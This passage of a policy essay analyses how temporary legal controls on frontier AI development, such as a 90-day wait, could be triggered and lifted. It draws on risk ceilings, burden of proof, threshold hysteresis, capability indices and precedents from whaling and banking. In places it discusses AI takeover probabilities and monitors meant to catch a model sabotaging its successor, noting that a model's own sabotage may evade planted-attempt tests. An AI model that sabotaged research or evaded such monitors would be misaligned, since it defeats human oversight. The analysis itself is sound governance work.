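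A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. It can combine several of these measures. Under the 90-day law, a company might argue that its monitors would catch a new model tampering with its successor, and support this with trials in which staff planted such tampering. The company would naturally choose favourable evidence, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the assessors. The group also warns that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it dislikes, and that the bias would be hard to prove. A rule could require each safety case to list the findings that would invalidate it, such as a planted attempt that the monitors missed. Officials would then know when to restore controls without judging the whole argument again.

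### A ceiling of 1% a month

To enforce its risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates of each company's risk. In its example, the assessors expect an 18-month takeoff at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI systems take over irreversibly. The group thinks the ceiling could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it translates this figure into an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

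Small monthly risks add up quickly. If the three companies each run a 1% risk every month, and the risks are independent, the probability of a takeover within a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{3 \times 12} \approx 0.30$$

or about 30%. It reaches 40% after 17 months. The 1% ceiling therefore fits the 40% target only if the takeoff lasts about as long as it would have at full speed. But the purpose of pacing is to make the takeoff longer, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain up to about a year on its own. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping to 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57%. It would be better to fix the total risk and set the monthly limit from that, revising it if the takeoff takes longer than expected.

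Both figures are extremely high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

Assessors probably cannot estimate such numbers accurately enough. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that METR's report on frontier AI risks, an existing outside assessment, contains no numerical estimates. Experience cannot settle the matter either, because a year without a takeover would still be 70% likely with three companies at the ceiling. One company would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its monthly risk was below 1%, even if its models did not change in that time.

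Modest errors would also matter a great deal. If each company's true risk were 0.5% a month, the yearly total would be about 17%, and if it were 2%, the total would be about 52%. I don't see how assessors could currently tell these cases apart.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project suggests using early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centres, because governments might have lost the power to respond by the time of a later sign, such as a billion deaths. But early signs are vaguer, and officials couldn't compare numbers from assessors who defined them differently.

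Assessors can probably judge more reliably whether a company has become safer since the last review, or whether one way of running a model is riskier than another. Their estimates would be useful for these comparisons even if the absolute numbers were wrong. Using a ceiling as the only test for lifting a control would make a rough judgment look like a measurement. Averaging the estimates makes this worse. If one assessor estimates 0.1% and another 1.8%, the average is just under the ceiling, although one of them thinks the company is running almost twice the permitted risk. A drafter could require every assessor's estimate to be below the ceiling, or at least require officials to publish the separate estimates and explain the disagreement before relaxing any control.

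## Deciding who must prove what

If assessors can't tell a 0.5% monthly risk from a 2% one, the evidence often won't show whether a control is still necessary. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. A drafter can set its three parts separately: who has to act, how strong their evidence must be, and what happens if nobody acts or the evidence falls short.

American drug law shows why it matters what happens when a regulator doesn't act. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that it is safe and effective, and can't sell it until the agency approves. A company that wants to start testing a drug on people also has to send in evidence, but it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. So although the company has to supply evidence in both cases, if the agency does nothing, the trial can go ahead but the sale can't.

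The 90-day law could be drafted either way, so that official silence ends the wait or keeps it in force.

### When the government has to justify the control

Requiring the government to justify a control keeps the control from outlasting its purpose, but this works only if officials can get the evidence they need. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already sold in the United States could stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency then largely stopped using that power until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

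The agency also needed some evidence of risk before it could order a company to test a chemical, so it had the least power to investigate the chemicals it knew least about. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it had to justify renewing the 90-day law but had no right to see what companies know about their own models.

### How small a risk is small enough

Which default is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $B$ be the gain from lifting the control if no disaster follows, $L$ the loss if lifting causes a disaster, and $p$ the probability that it does. If keeping the control counts as zero, the expected value of lifting it is

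$$(1-p)B - pL$$

which is positive when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

When $L$ is 99 times $B$, officials should lift the control only if the risk is below 1%.

Both quantities are easy to overstate. $B$ covers only what the control delays, so if a cure arrives a year late, the loss is one year of the cure and not the cure itself. $B$ is smaller still if companies use the freed computing power to spread existing AI and build scientific tools like the protein-structure system AlphaFold, as IFP hopes they would. $p$ covers only disasters that lifting the control would cause, not those that would happen anyway because a rival state continued the research.

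People disagree most about $L$, and the cut-off is very sensitive to it:

| Loss from disaster, compared with the gain from lifting | Lift only if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |

People could agree about every test result and still never agree on whether to lift the 90-day law, because they have different disasters in mind. Suppose everybody agrees that lifting it carries a 3% risk of disaster. Someone thinking of a very costly cyberattack, with harm nine times as large as the benefit of lifting the law, would lift it. Someone thinking of human extinction would keep it, even if the estimate fell to 0.1%.

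This is also why they disagree about the burden of proof. With a cut-off of 0.01%, no evidence developers could produce in the next few years would be enough, so requiring them to prove safety amounts to a ban. With a cut-off of 10%, the government would have to show a risk higher than many worried researchers would estimate, so requiring it to prove danger amounts to repeal. If a legislature debated $L$ openly, it would at least know which of these it was choosing.

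By the same formula, if keeping a company's research on hold carried no risk, the 1% monthly risk ceiling in the AI Futures Project's example would make sense only if a month of that company's progress were worth at least a 99th of the loss from an AI takeover. Hardly anyone would accept that valuation. The group suggests setting the ceiling at whatever level the United States could achieve by itself, and adjusting it if China regulates or speeds up. It is therefore treating waiting as dangerous too.

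The strength of evidence required is a separate choice from the cut-off, and the usual standard in civil lawsuits, "more likely than not", can give the wrong result. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 5%. The risk is more likely than not below the cut-off, but the assessor's overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2.1%, which is twice the cut-off. It would be better for the law to require an overall estimate of the risk, including the bad possibilities, than a finding that the risk is probably low.

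The formula treats lifting as a single decision, though officials can usually decide again in three months. If much better evidence would be available by then, waiting is worth more than zero and the cut-off should be lower. This argument for waiting doesn't apply if the delay would only add to the overhang.

### The whaling moratorium

A control that stays until someone makes the case for lifting it can last for decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member governments set catch limits for large whales, voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision also required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. But it did not require the Commission to change the limits, and any change takes three quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting members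 could keep them at zero.

The Commission's scientists developed a procedure for setting safe catch limits from past catches and surveys of the whale population. It gives lower limits when the surveys are uncertain and allows no hunting of a stock below 54% of its original size. They tested it by simulating a century of whaling with deliberate errors in the data. The Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest. A year later the Commission accepted the procedure, but it would not set limits until members had also agreed on inspectors and observers. Those talks broke down in 2006.

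The demand for inspection was reasonable, but it wasn't the only obstacle. The text called for an assessment of whale stocks, but many of the voters were deciding whether people should hunt whales at all. Several governments opposed commercial whaling on ethical grounds, so no evidence about the number of whales would have won their votes.

Governments that wanted to hunt found ways around the whaling moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it, so under the treaty it wasn't bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a disputed reservation that let it hunt. Japan withdrew its own objection under American pressure and hunted under an exemption for scientific research. In 2018 it proposed a return to commercial catch limits, lost by 41 votes to 27, and announced it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters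 in July 2019.

Conservationists reply that keeping the limits at zero under the moratorium was correct even if the procedure was sound. The Commission had set limits too high for decades, and Soviet fleets had hidden nearly 180,000 catches from it, a fact that became public only in the 1990s. Whales breed slowly, so a stock can take many decades to recover from a mistake, and $L$ was therefore large. Demand for whale meat has also fallen a long way, so $B$ was small.

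I find this convincing about the outcome, but it doesn't justify the exit clause. The 1982 vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, so two members changing sides would have defeated the proposal, and the promised review may have won some of the 25 votes in favor. If governments come to see such promises as empty, they will be less willing to accept the next temporary control. A state that left an AI agreement could also endanger everyone, whereas Japan's departure mostly affected whales near Japan.

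A drafter who wants the decision to depend on evidence could require a large majority to approve the test and then let the regulator apply it. In the whaling case, members could accept the scientific procedure and still block every result it produced.

### Companies hold the evidence

The Soviet catches show the risk of relying on figures from the people being regulated, but an AI regulator has few other sources. Developers hold the training records, the logs of how staff use new models and the unreleased models themselves. Testing finished products would not replace this information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

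The alternative is to put outsiders inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get employee-like access, because some evidence is too commercially sensitive, or too useful to malicious actors, to publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them.

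METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such access can produce. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate was roughly a doubling of speed, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The range runs from hardly any acceleration to a large one, so neither a government trying to prove danger nor a company trying to disprove it could rely on it, and the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

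The public also can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions mattered.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's work, for instance, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

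Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

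Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most serious restriction for lifting a control. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. The 90-day law would govern these models, since a company often uses a new model in its own research before releasing it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require companies to give a regulator the same unredacted version.

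Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. However, an auditor who checks that a company follows its own rules would not necessarily produce evidence that the rules are good enough to lift a control.

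Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outsiders should first produce much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. If she is right, a law that made companies prove safety today would leave officials ruling on claims that nobody knows how to check.

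### Splitting the burden and moving it

The law can require one side to supply the evidence and the other to make the case. Under the 90-day law, companies could be required to give the regulator their assessors' full reports every quarter, while the government would have to decide what the reports showed and defend its decision in public. If a company withheld something, officials could assume it was unfavourable, as courts sometimes do when a party to a lawsuit destroys documents. Amodei's proposed federal law would include embedded evaluators as well as the speed limit, so the people gathering this evidence would already be in place.

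The burden of persuasion could also move over time. For the first year, while officials know little, companies would have to show that a shorter wait was safe. After that, the government would have to show that the danger persisted, or the wait would fall from 90 days to 60. By then the regulator would have four quarterly reports, and overhang would have made delay more harmful. But a fixed date rewards obstruction. A company could hold back evidence until the year was over, and a government that wanted the control gone could understaff its own regulator.

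Tying the shift in the burden of proof to evidence avoids some of these problems. American courts do something similar in employment discrimination cases. A worker first presents enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, the employer then has to give a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker can try to show that the reason is a pretext. For AI, a company would submit a safety case, and outside evaluators would check whether it supported its conclusion. If it did, the regulator would have perhaps 60 days to rebut it. If the regulator did not respond, the control would be relaxed by one step but not ended.

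Evaluators can already do that kind of check, and a company won't always pass. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Under a shifting burden of proof, the February report would have left the control as it was. The August report might have moved the burden to the government, which could then have cited the disputed threshold as its reason for keeping the wait.

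## Setting the release threshold apart from the trigger

Whichever side has to prove its case, the law needs a release threshold, the level at which officials may relax the control. If this is the same as the trigger, the level that set the control off, measurement error alone will switch the control on and off when the true pace of AI progress is close to that level. This would happen, for example, if the 90-day law applied once progress reached twice its earlier rate and was lifted when progress dropped below that.

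A thermostat has the same problem. If it started the boiler just below 20°C and stopped it just above, the boiler would switch on and off every few minutes. So thermostats leave a gap, for example by starting the heating at 19°C and stopping it at 21°C. Between those temperatures, the boiler stays as it was. This is called hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as the current reading.

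In this design, an AI control has a trigger $U$ and a lower release threshold $L$. Officials impose the control when an indicator reaches $U$, and lift it only after the indicator has stayed at or below $L$ for $k$ readings in a row.

### A worked example

Suppose the indicator is the pace of AI progress divided by a baseline pace, so that 1.0 means no speed-up, and the trigger is 2.0. Officials measure the indicator every quarter with a standard error of 0.3, so about two thirds of readings fall within 0.3 of the true value.

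If 2.0 is the only threshold and the true pace is exactly 2.0, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below it. On average, half the readings fall on the opposite side from the previous one, so the control switches on or off about twice a year although nothing about AI has changed.

Now suppose $L$ is 1.4 and release requires two readings at or below it. If the true pace is still 2.0, a single reading falls that low about 2.3% of the time, and both readings in any given pair do about 0.05% of the time.

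The price is delay. If each reading has a probability $p$ of being at or below $L$, the average wait for two in a row is $(1+p)/p^2$ quarters:

| True pace | Chance that one reading is 1.4 or lower | Average wait for release |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | about 490 years |
| 1.7 | 16% | 46 quarters |
| 1.4 | 50% | 6 quarters |
| 1.2 | 75% | 3.1 quarters |
| 1.0 | 91% | 2.3 quarters |

The wait is short if progress has returned to normal. It is a year and a half if the pace has settled at the release threshold, and more than 11 years if it has settled at 1.7, halfway between the thresholds. At 1.7 the control would also be in force about 88% of the time, because one high reading imposes it and two low ones are needed to release it. A legislature might want that, but it should know that the choice of $k$ contributes to this result as much as the choice of $L$.

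The wait grows quickly as $k$ increases. American bank regulators generally look for four good quarters in a row before a weak bank leaves its recovery plan. With $k = 4$ in this example, the average wait would be about five quarters at a true pace of 1.0, but 30 quarters at 1.4.

The 0.05% figure also assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which may well be wrong. If each reading averaged the past four quarterly figures, successive readings would share three quarters of their data, and the chance of two false low readings would be about 0.8%, some 16 times higher. An error that never changes, such as a badly chosen baseline, would raise the chance to the full 2.3%, however many readings were required.

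### Why a gap makes sense even without noise

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, found the same structure in a firm's decision to start or stop production when the price of its product moves unpredictably. Starting costs money that the firm can't recover. Without uncertainty, the firm should enter when the price covers its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and leave when the price falls below its running costs minus interest on any cost of leaving. Uncertainty raises the best entry price and lowers the best exit price.

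Uncertainty about future prices can greatly widen the gap between the price at which a firm enters a market and the price at which it leaves. Suppose a firm has running costs of 1 per unit, an entry cost of 4 and no exit cost, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If it expected the price never to change, it would enter at 1.10 and leave at 1.00. If the price varies by about 10% a year, in Dixit's model the firm enters at about 1.47 and leaves at about 0.77. It stays open at a loss because closing would mean paying the entry cost again if the price recovered. Dixit found that even small sunk costs produce a considerable gap, which helps to explain why, as his *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) notes, real firms put up with operating losses for long periods.

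Similarly, when a government imposes a control, it has to hire inspectors, and companies have to reorganise their research. If it lifts the control too early and has to reimpose it, that work must be repeated, and the government can't undo whatever companies did with their newest models in the meantime. Both are reasons to put $L$ well below the level at which the control only just seems worth having.

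The theory also raises $U$, which may appeal less to people who want early controls. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the think tank AEI, argues that regulators hold a kind of option: they can act now or keep their authority until they know more, and a premature law gives up that flexibility. This is a fair point about most AI legislation, but an option is only worth holding if it will still exist later. If AI research sped up so much that officials had only a few months to respond, they could lose the chance to act by waiting for better evidence. Rinehart replies that regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection and product recalls, though neither was designed for models that a company uses only internally.

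The gap is not always wide. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, applied the same method to research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that the best exit point can come early, so a firm sometimes drops a project that it still expects to be profitable. The value of a control meant to give safety research more time depends partly on the uncertain results of that research, so the case for keeping the control until the evidence is overwhelming is weaker than the factory example suggests. If the safety work is producing nothing, a low $L$ mostly prolongs the burden of the control.

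### Lockdowns with separate on and off switches

The best-known policy model with two thresholds is in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two years of the epidemic in Britain. Social distancing and school closures started when weekly new cases in intensive care passed an "on" trigger, and stopped when they fell below an "off" trigger. Isolation of the sick and quarantine of their households continued throughout. In one illustration, the triggers were 100 and 50 cases a week, and distancing and closures were in force about two thirds of the time.

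These are the simulated deaths if each infected person initially infects 2.4 others and the government uses all four measures. With no measures, there were 510,000 simulated deaths.

| "On" trigger (weekly intensive-care cases) | "Off" at 25% of it | "Off" at 50% | "Off" at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 |

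Lowering the "off" trigger from the last column's value to the first's cut deaths by about a fifth to a quarter in every row. Lowering the "on" trigger from 400 to 60 had a much larger effect, cutting deaths by more than three quarters. Early action mattered partly because intensive-care cases lag any change in policy by two to three weeks.

The more surprising result is that the "off" trigger made no difference to the share of time under restrictions. A lower one gave longer lockdowns but also longer breaks. Suppose cases grow at a rate $g$ when the measures are off and shrink at a rate $d$ when they are on. Falling from $U$ to $L$ takes $\ln(U/L)/d$ weeks, and climbing back takes $\ln(U/L)/g$. The share of time under restrictions is therefore

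$$\frac{1/d}{1/d + 1/g} = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

and the thresholds cancel out. They only set the length of the cycle, a question that the mathematician Timothy Gowers took up in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?* Halving $L$ from a half of $U$ to a quarter doubles the cycle. The formula leaves out immunity and delays, but it accounts for the simulated result.

All this happened in a simulation, and Britain never tied its lockdowns to an automatic rule of this kind. The cycle would also work differently for AI, because capability, unlike infections, doesn't fall while controls are in place. Companies would advance each time controls lapsed, so each new period of control would start with more capable models than the last.

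### How noisy the real indicator is

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and it is probably the best public candidate for the indicator. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These are models that work through a problem at length before answering. Models of the older kind had improved by 6 points a year. Quarterly readings calculated from the published scores look like this:

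| Quarter | Best score at the end | Gain | Pace against 14 a year | Pace against 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Measured against the recent trend, the readings have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the same as the error in the worked example, even though a straight line fits the whole period. The scatter comes partly from the timing of releases and partly from error in the scores. The 90% interval around a recent score is about three points either way, while normal progress is 3.5 points a quarter.

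The last column shows how much the result depends on the baseline. A trigger of 2.0 would have gone off in late 2025 against a baseline of 6 points a year, but not at all against 14. Even the older baseline is uncertain. Epoch AI had previously estimated 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9, while the later figures give 2.3. Whether a legal trigger of 2.0 went off would have depended on which edition of the analysis officials used, so the law has to state the baseline.

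Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed them at 169 and 166. Those revisions of three and two points are nearly as large as a quarter's progress.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch AI's forecast, fitted to data from 1 September, put the November trend at about 168, with a 90% range for the next record-setting model reaching about 174. The new score was therefore at the upper edge of what steady progress would produce. If revisions since September raised the whole scale by two or three points, the score was comfortably within the range.

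Other measures also give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four in April. Three showed faster progress since reasoning models arrived, while the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. Several curves fitted the three almost equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. All three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

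IFP reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's own benchmarking, unlike Epoch AI's, suggested that its Mythos models were on a new, steeper trend line. The METR study described earlier used Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the study's central estimate: since October 2025, scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The width of that interval implies a standard error of about 0.3. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

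Under the worked example's thresholds, a value of 1.9 is just short of imposing a control, and 1.4 is low enough to count towards releasing one. The same data from one study support both values. The study took METR's team 11 weeks, so a quarterly measurement of this quality would keep such a team busy almost all year.

Attributing the speed-up to AI is a further difficulty. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and requires that AI could plausibly be the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If a law counted only that part, a speed-up of 1.9 times would count as about 1.7. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that it already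 had.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index had risen steadily, and it credited an above-trend new model to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution made up for slower gains elsewhere, but an official could cite either. Companies' descriptions of their own pace are too imprecise to use as measurements.

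A high score may not mean that AI can do the research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. In an earlier round, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which are much of what people mean by research taste.

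### When release should depend on something else

A gap between thresholds helps with noise, but not with an indicator that the control itself pushes down. Suppose AI progress would run at 2.2 times the baseline without the 90-day law, and the law holds it to 1.3. Under the two-threshold rule, officials would lift the law after about four quarters on average. The pace would return to 2.2, and a reading above the trigger would bring the law back little more than a quarter later. This cycle would repeat about every 16 months without anyone learning whether the law was still needed. Lowering $L$ to 1.0 would slow the cycle, but only by keeping the law in force for more than 11 years on average, whether or not the danger had passed.

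So pace can be a reasonable trigger but a poor test for release, with two exceptions. The first is a false alarm. The law did not affect readings from before it took effect, and analysts keep improving them, as the revisions to Epoch AI's index show. If the corrected figures put the earlier pace at or below $L$, the warning was a mistake and the law should end. The second is a pace that officials measure outside the control, such as in the supervised trial that compares research teams using new and old models. Officials can apply the two-threshold rule directly to such a result.

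If the warning that triggered the control was right, release should depend on whether safeguards can cope with the pace of AI progress. Suppose officials plant 500 attempts at sabotage in a company's research and count how many its monitors catch. They might lift the control after two rounds in which the monitors catch at least 99%, and restore it if a later round falls below 95%. Monitors that actually catch 97% of attempts would pass a single round only about 0.25% of the time. If that is too often, officials can plant more attempts, whereas a better measurement of the pace of AI progress would require waiting for more quarters of data. The weakness of this test is that a model's own attempts may be harder to spot than the ones people plant.

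This measure also needs a gap between its trigger and release thresholds, because a company near a single pass mark would otherwise move in and out of the control with each round of testing. The pace of progress still matters because it determines how soon a test result goes out of date. At twice the baseline pace, monitors that passed in January would by July face models a year's normal progress ahead of those in the test, so officials would have to repeat the test about twice as often.

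## How banks leave corrective action

For more than three decades, American bank regulators have imposed and lifted restrictions according to each bank's measured capital, which is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital can lose $8 million before its depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything. Congress created this system, called prompt corrective action, in 1991, after a crisis in which regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open for years and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

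### Five capital categories

The statute, in U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, tells regulators to sort banks into five categories and leaves them to set most of the levels. These are the ones for national banks, from OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC):

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
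|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

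The first three ratios use increasingly strict definitions of capital and divide it by assets weighted for risk, so a typical mortgage counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk. A bank has to meet all four levels to stay in one of the top two categories.

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank can't increase its assets from one quarter to the next, and it needs approval to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business. It has 45 days to file a capital restoration plan with yearly targets. The regulator normally has 60 days to respond, and it can accept only a plan that makes realistic assumptions and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. If the bank doesn't file an acceptable plan, or fails to carry it out, it is treated as significantly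 undercapitalized.

At that level, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or dismiss managers. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or pay rises without permission. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes the bank over and usually sells it or winds it up. The regulator can do something else only if it explains why in writing and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes and justifies it again.

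### Which limits end first

The basic restrictions depend on the bank's capital category, so they end when the category changes, usually on the date the bank's next quarterly report is due. A bank with a total capital ratio of 7.9% can't grow without an accepted plan, but at 8.0% it can, if its other ratios are high enough. Because the restrictions start and end at the same threshold, a bank near it can move in and out of them repeatedly. This is tolerable because a growth limit is easy to switch on and off, and a bank can usually do only limited damage in one quarter.

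The owner's obligations last longer than the restrictions on the bank. If a company controls the bank, the regulator can't accept a plan unless that company guarantees that the bank will comply with it. The guarantee runs until the bank has been adequately capitalized on average in each of four consecutive quarters. In American law the four-quarter test applies only to this guarantee, so a bank can start growing again after one good report while its owner stays liable for most of another year. The owner's liability is limited to 5% of the bank's assets or the amount needed to restore its capital, whichever is smaller.

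An OCC order to an individual bank, such as one to sell a subsidiary or cut back a risky activity, normally stands until the OCC changes or withdraws it, even while the OCC is considering the bank's request to do so. A bank under an order to hold a particular level of capital can't count as well capitalized, however high its ratios are. The OCC can also treat a bank as one category lower when examiners find it unsafe, although it can't move a bank into the lowest category this way.

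### India's four clean quarters

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, restricts banks that breach thresholds for capital, leverage or bad loans under its *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Scheduled Commercial Banks* (2021). RBI will consider lifting the restrictions after four quarterly statements in a row without a breach, one of them an audited annual statement. RBI must also have "supervisory comfort", which includes a judgement about whether the bank's profits will last. Before this framework, release depended on RBI's assessment of the bank's finances, without an explicit rule, according to CARE Ratings' *RBI Issues Revised PCA Framework* (2021).

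Central Bank of India, a state-owned commercial bank despite its name, spent more than five years under restrictions. RBI imposed them in June 2017 because the bank was losing money and had too many bad loans, according to Business Standard's *RBI removes Central Bank of India from PCA framework...*. In March 2017 its net bad loans, those not covered by money it had set aside, were 10.2% of its lending. They had fallen to 3.93% by June 2022, according to 5paisa's *Shares of Central Bank rally 15%...*. Restrictions begin at 6%. RBI released the bank that September, making it the last state-owned bank to leave.

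In its announcement, RBI cited the bank's assessed figures for the year to March 2022 and its written promise to stay within the limits. RBI attached conditions and continued to monitor the bank. A year earlier, when it released Indian Overseas Bank, which is also state-owned, RBI had relied on that bank's published results. RBI had presumably checked the assessed figures, which would make them the better test, because banks have an interest in reporting few bad loans.

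RBI also changed the rules while Central Bank of India was under them. Profitability was one of the measures that triggered restrictions in 2017, but from January 2022 it was only part of the judgement about release. The change may have been sensible, but the drafter of an AI control should say whether a company has to pass the test that applied when the control began or the one in force when it asks to leave. If the control lasted five years, its original benchmarks would almost certainly be out of date.

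### The Wells Fargo asset cap

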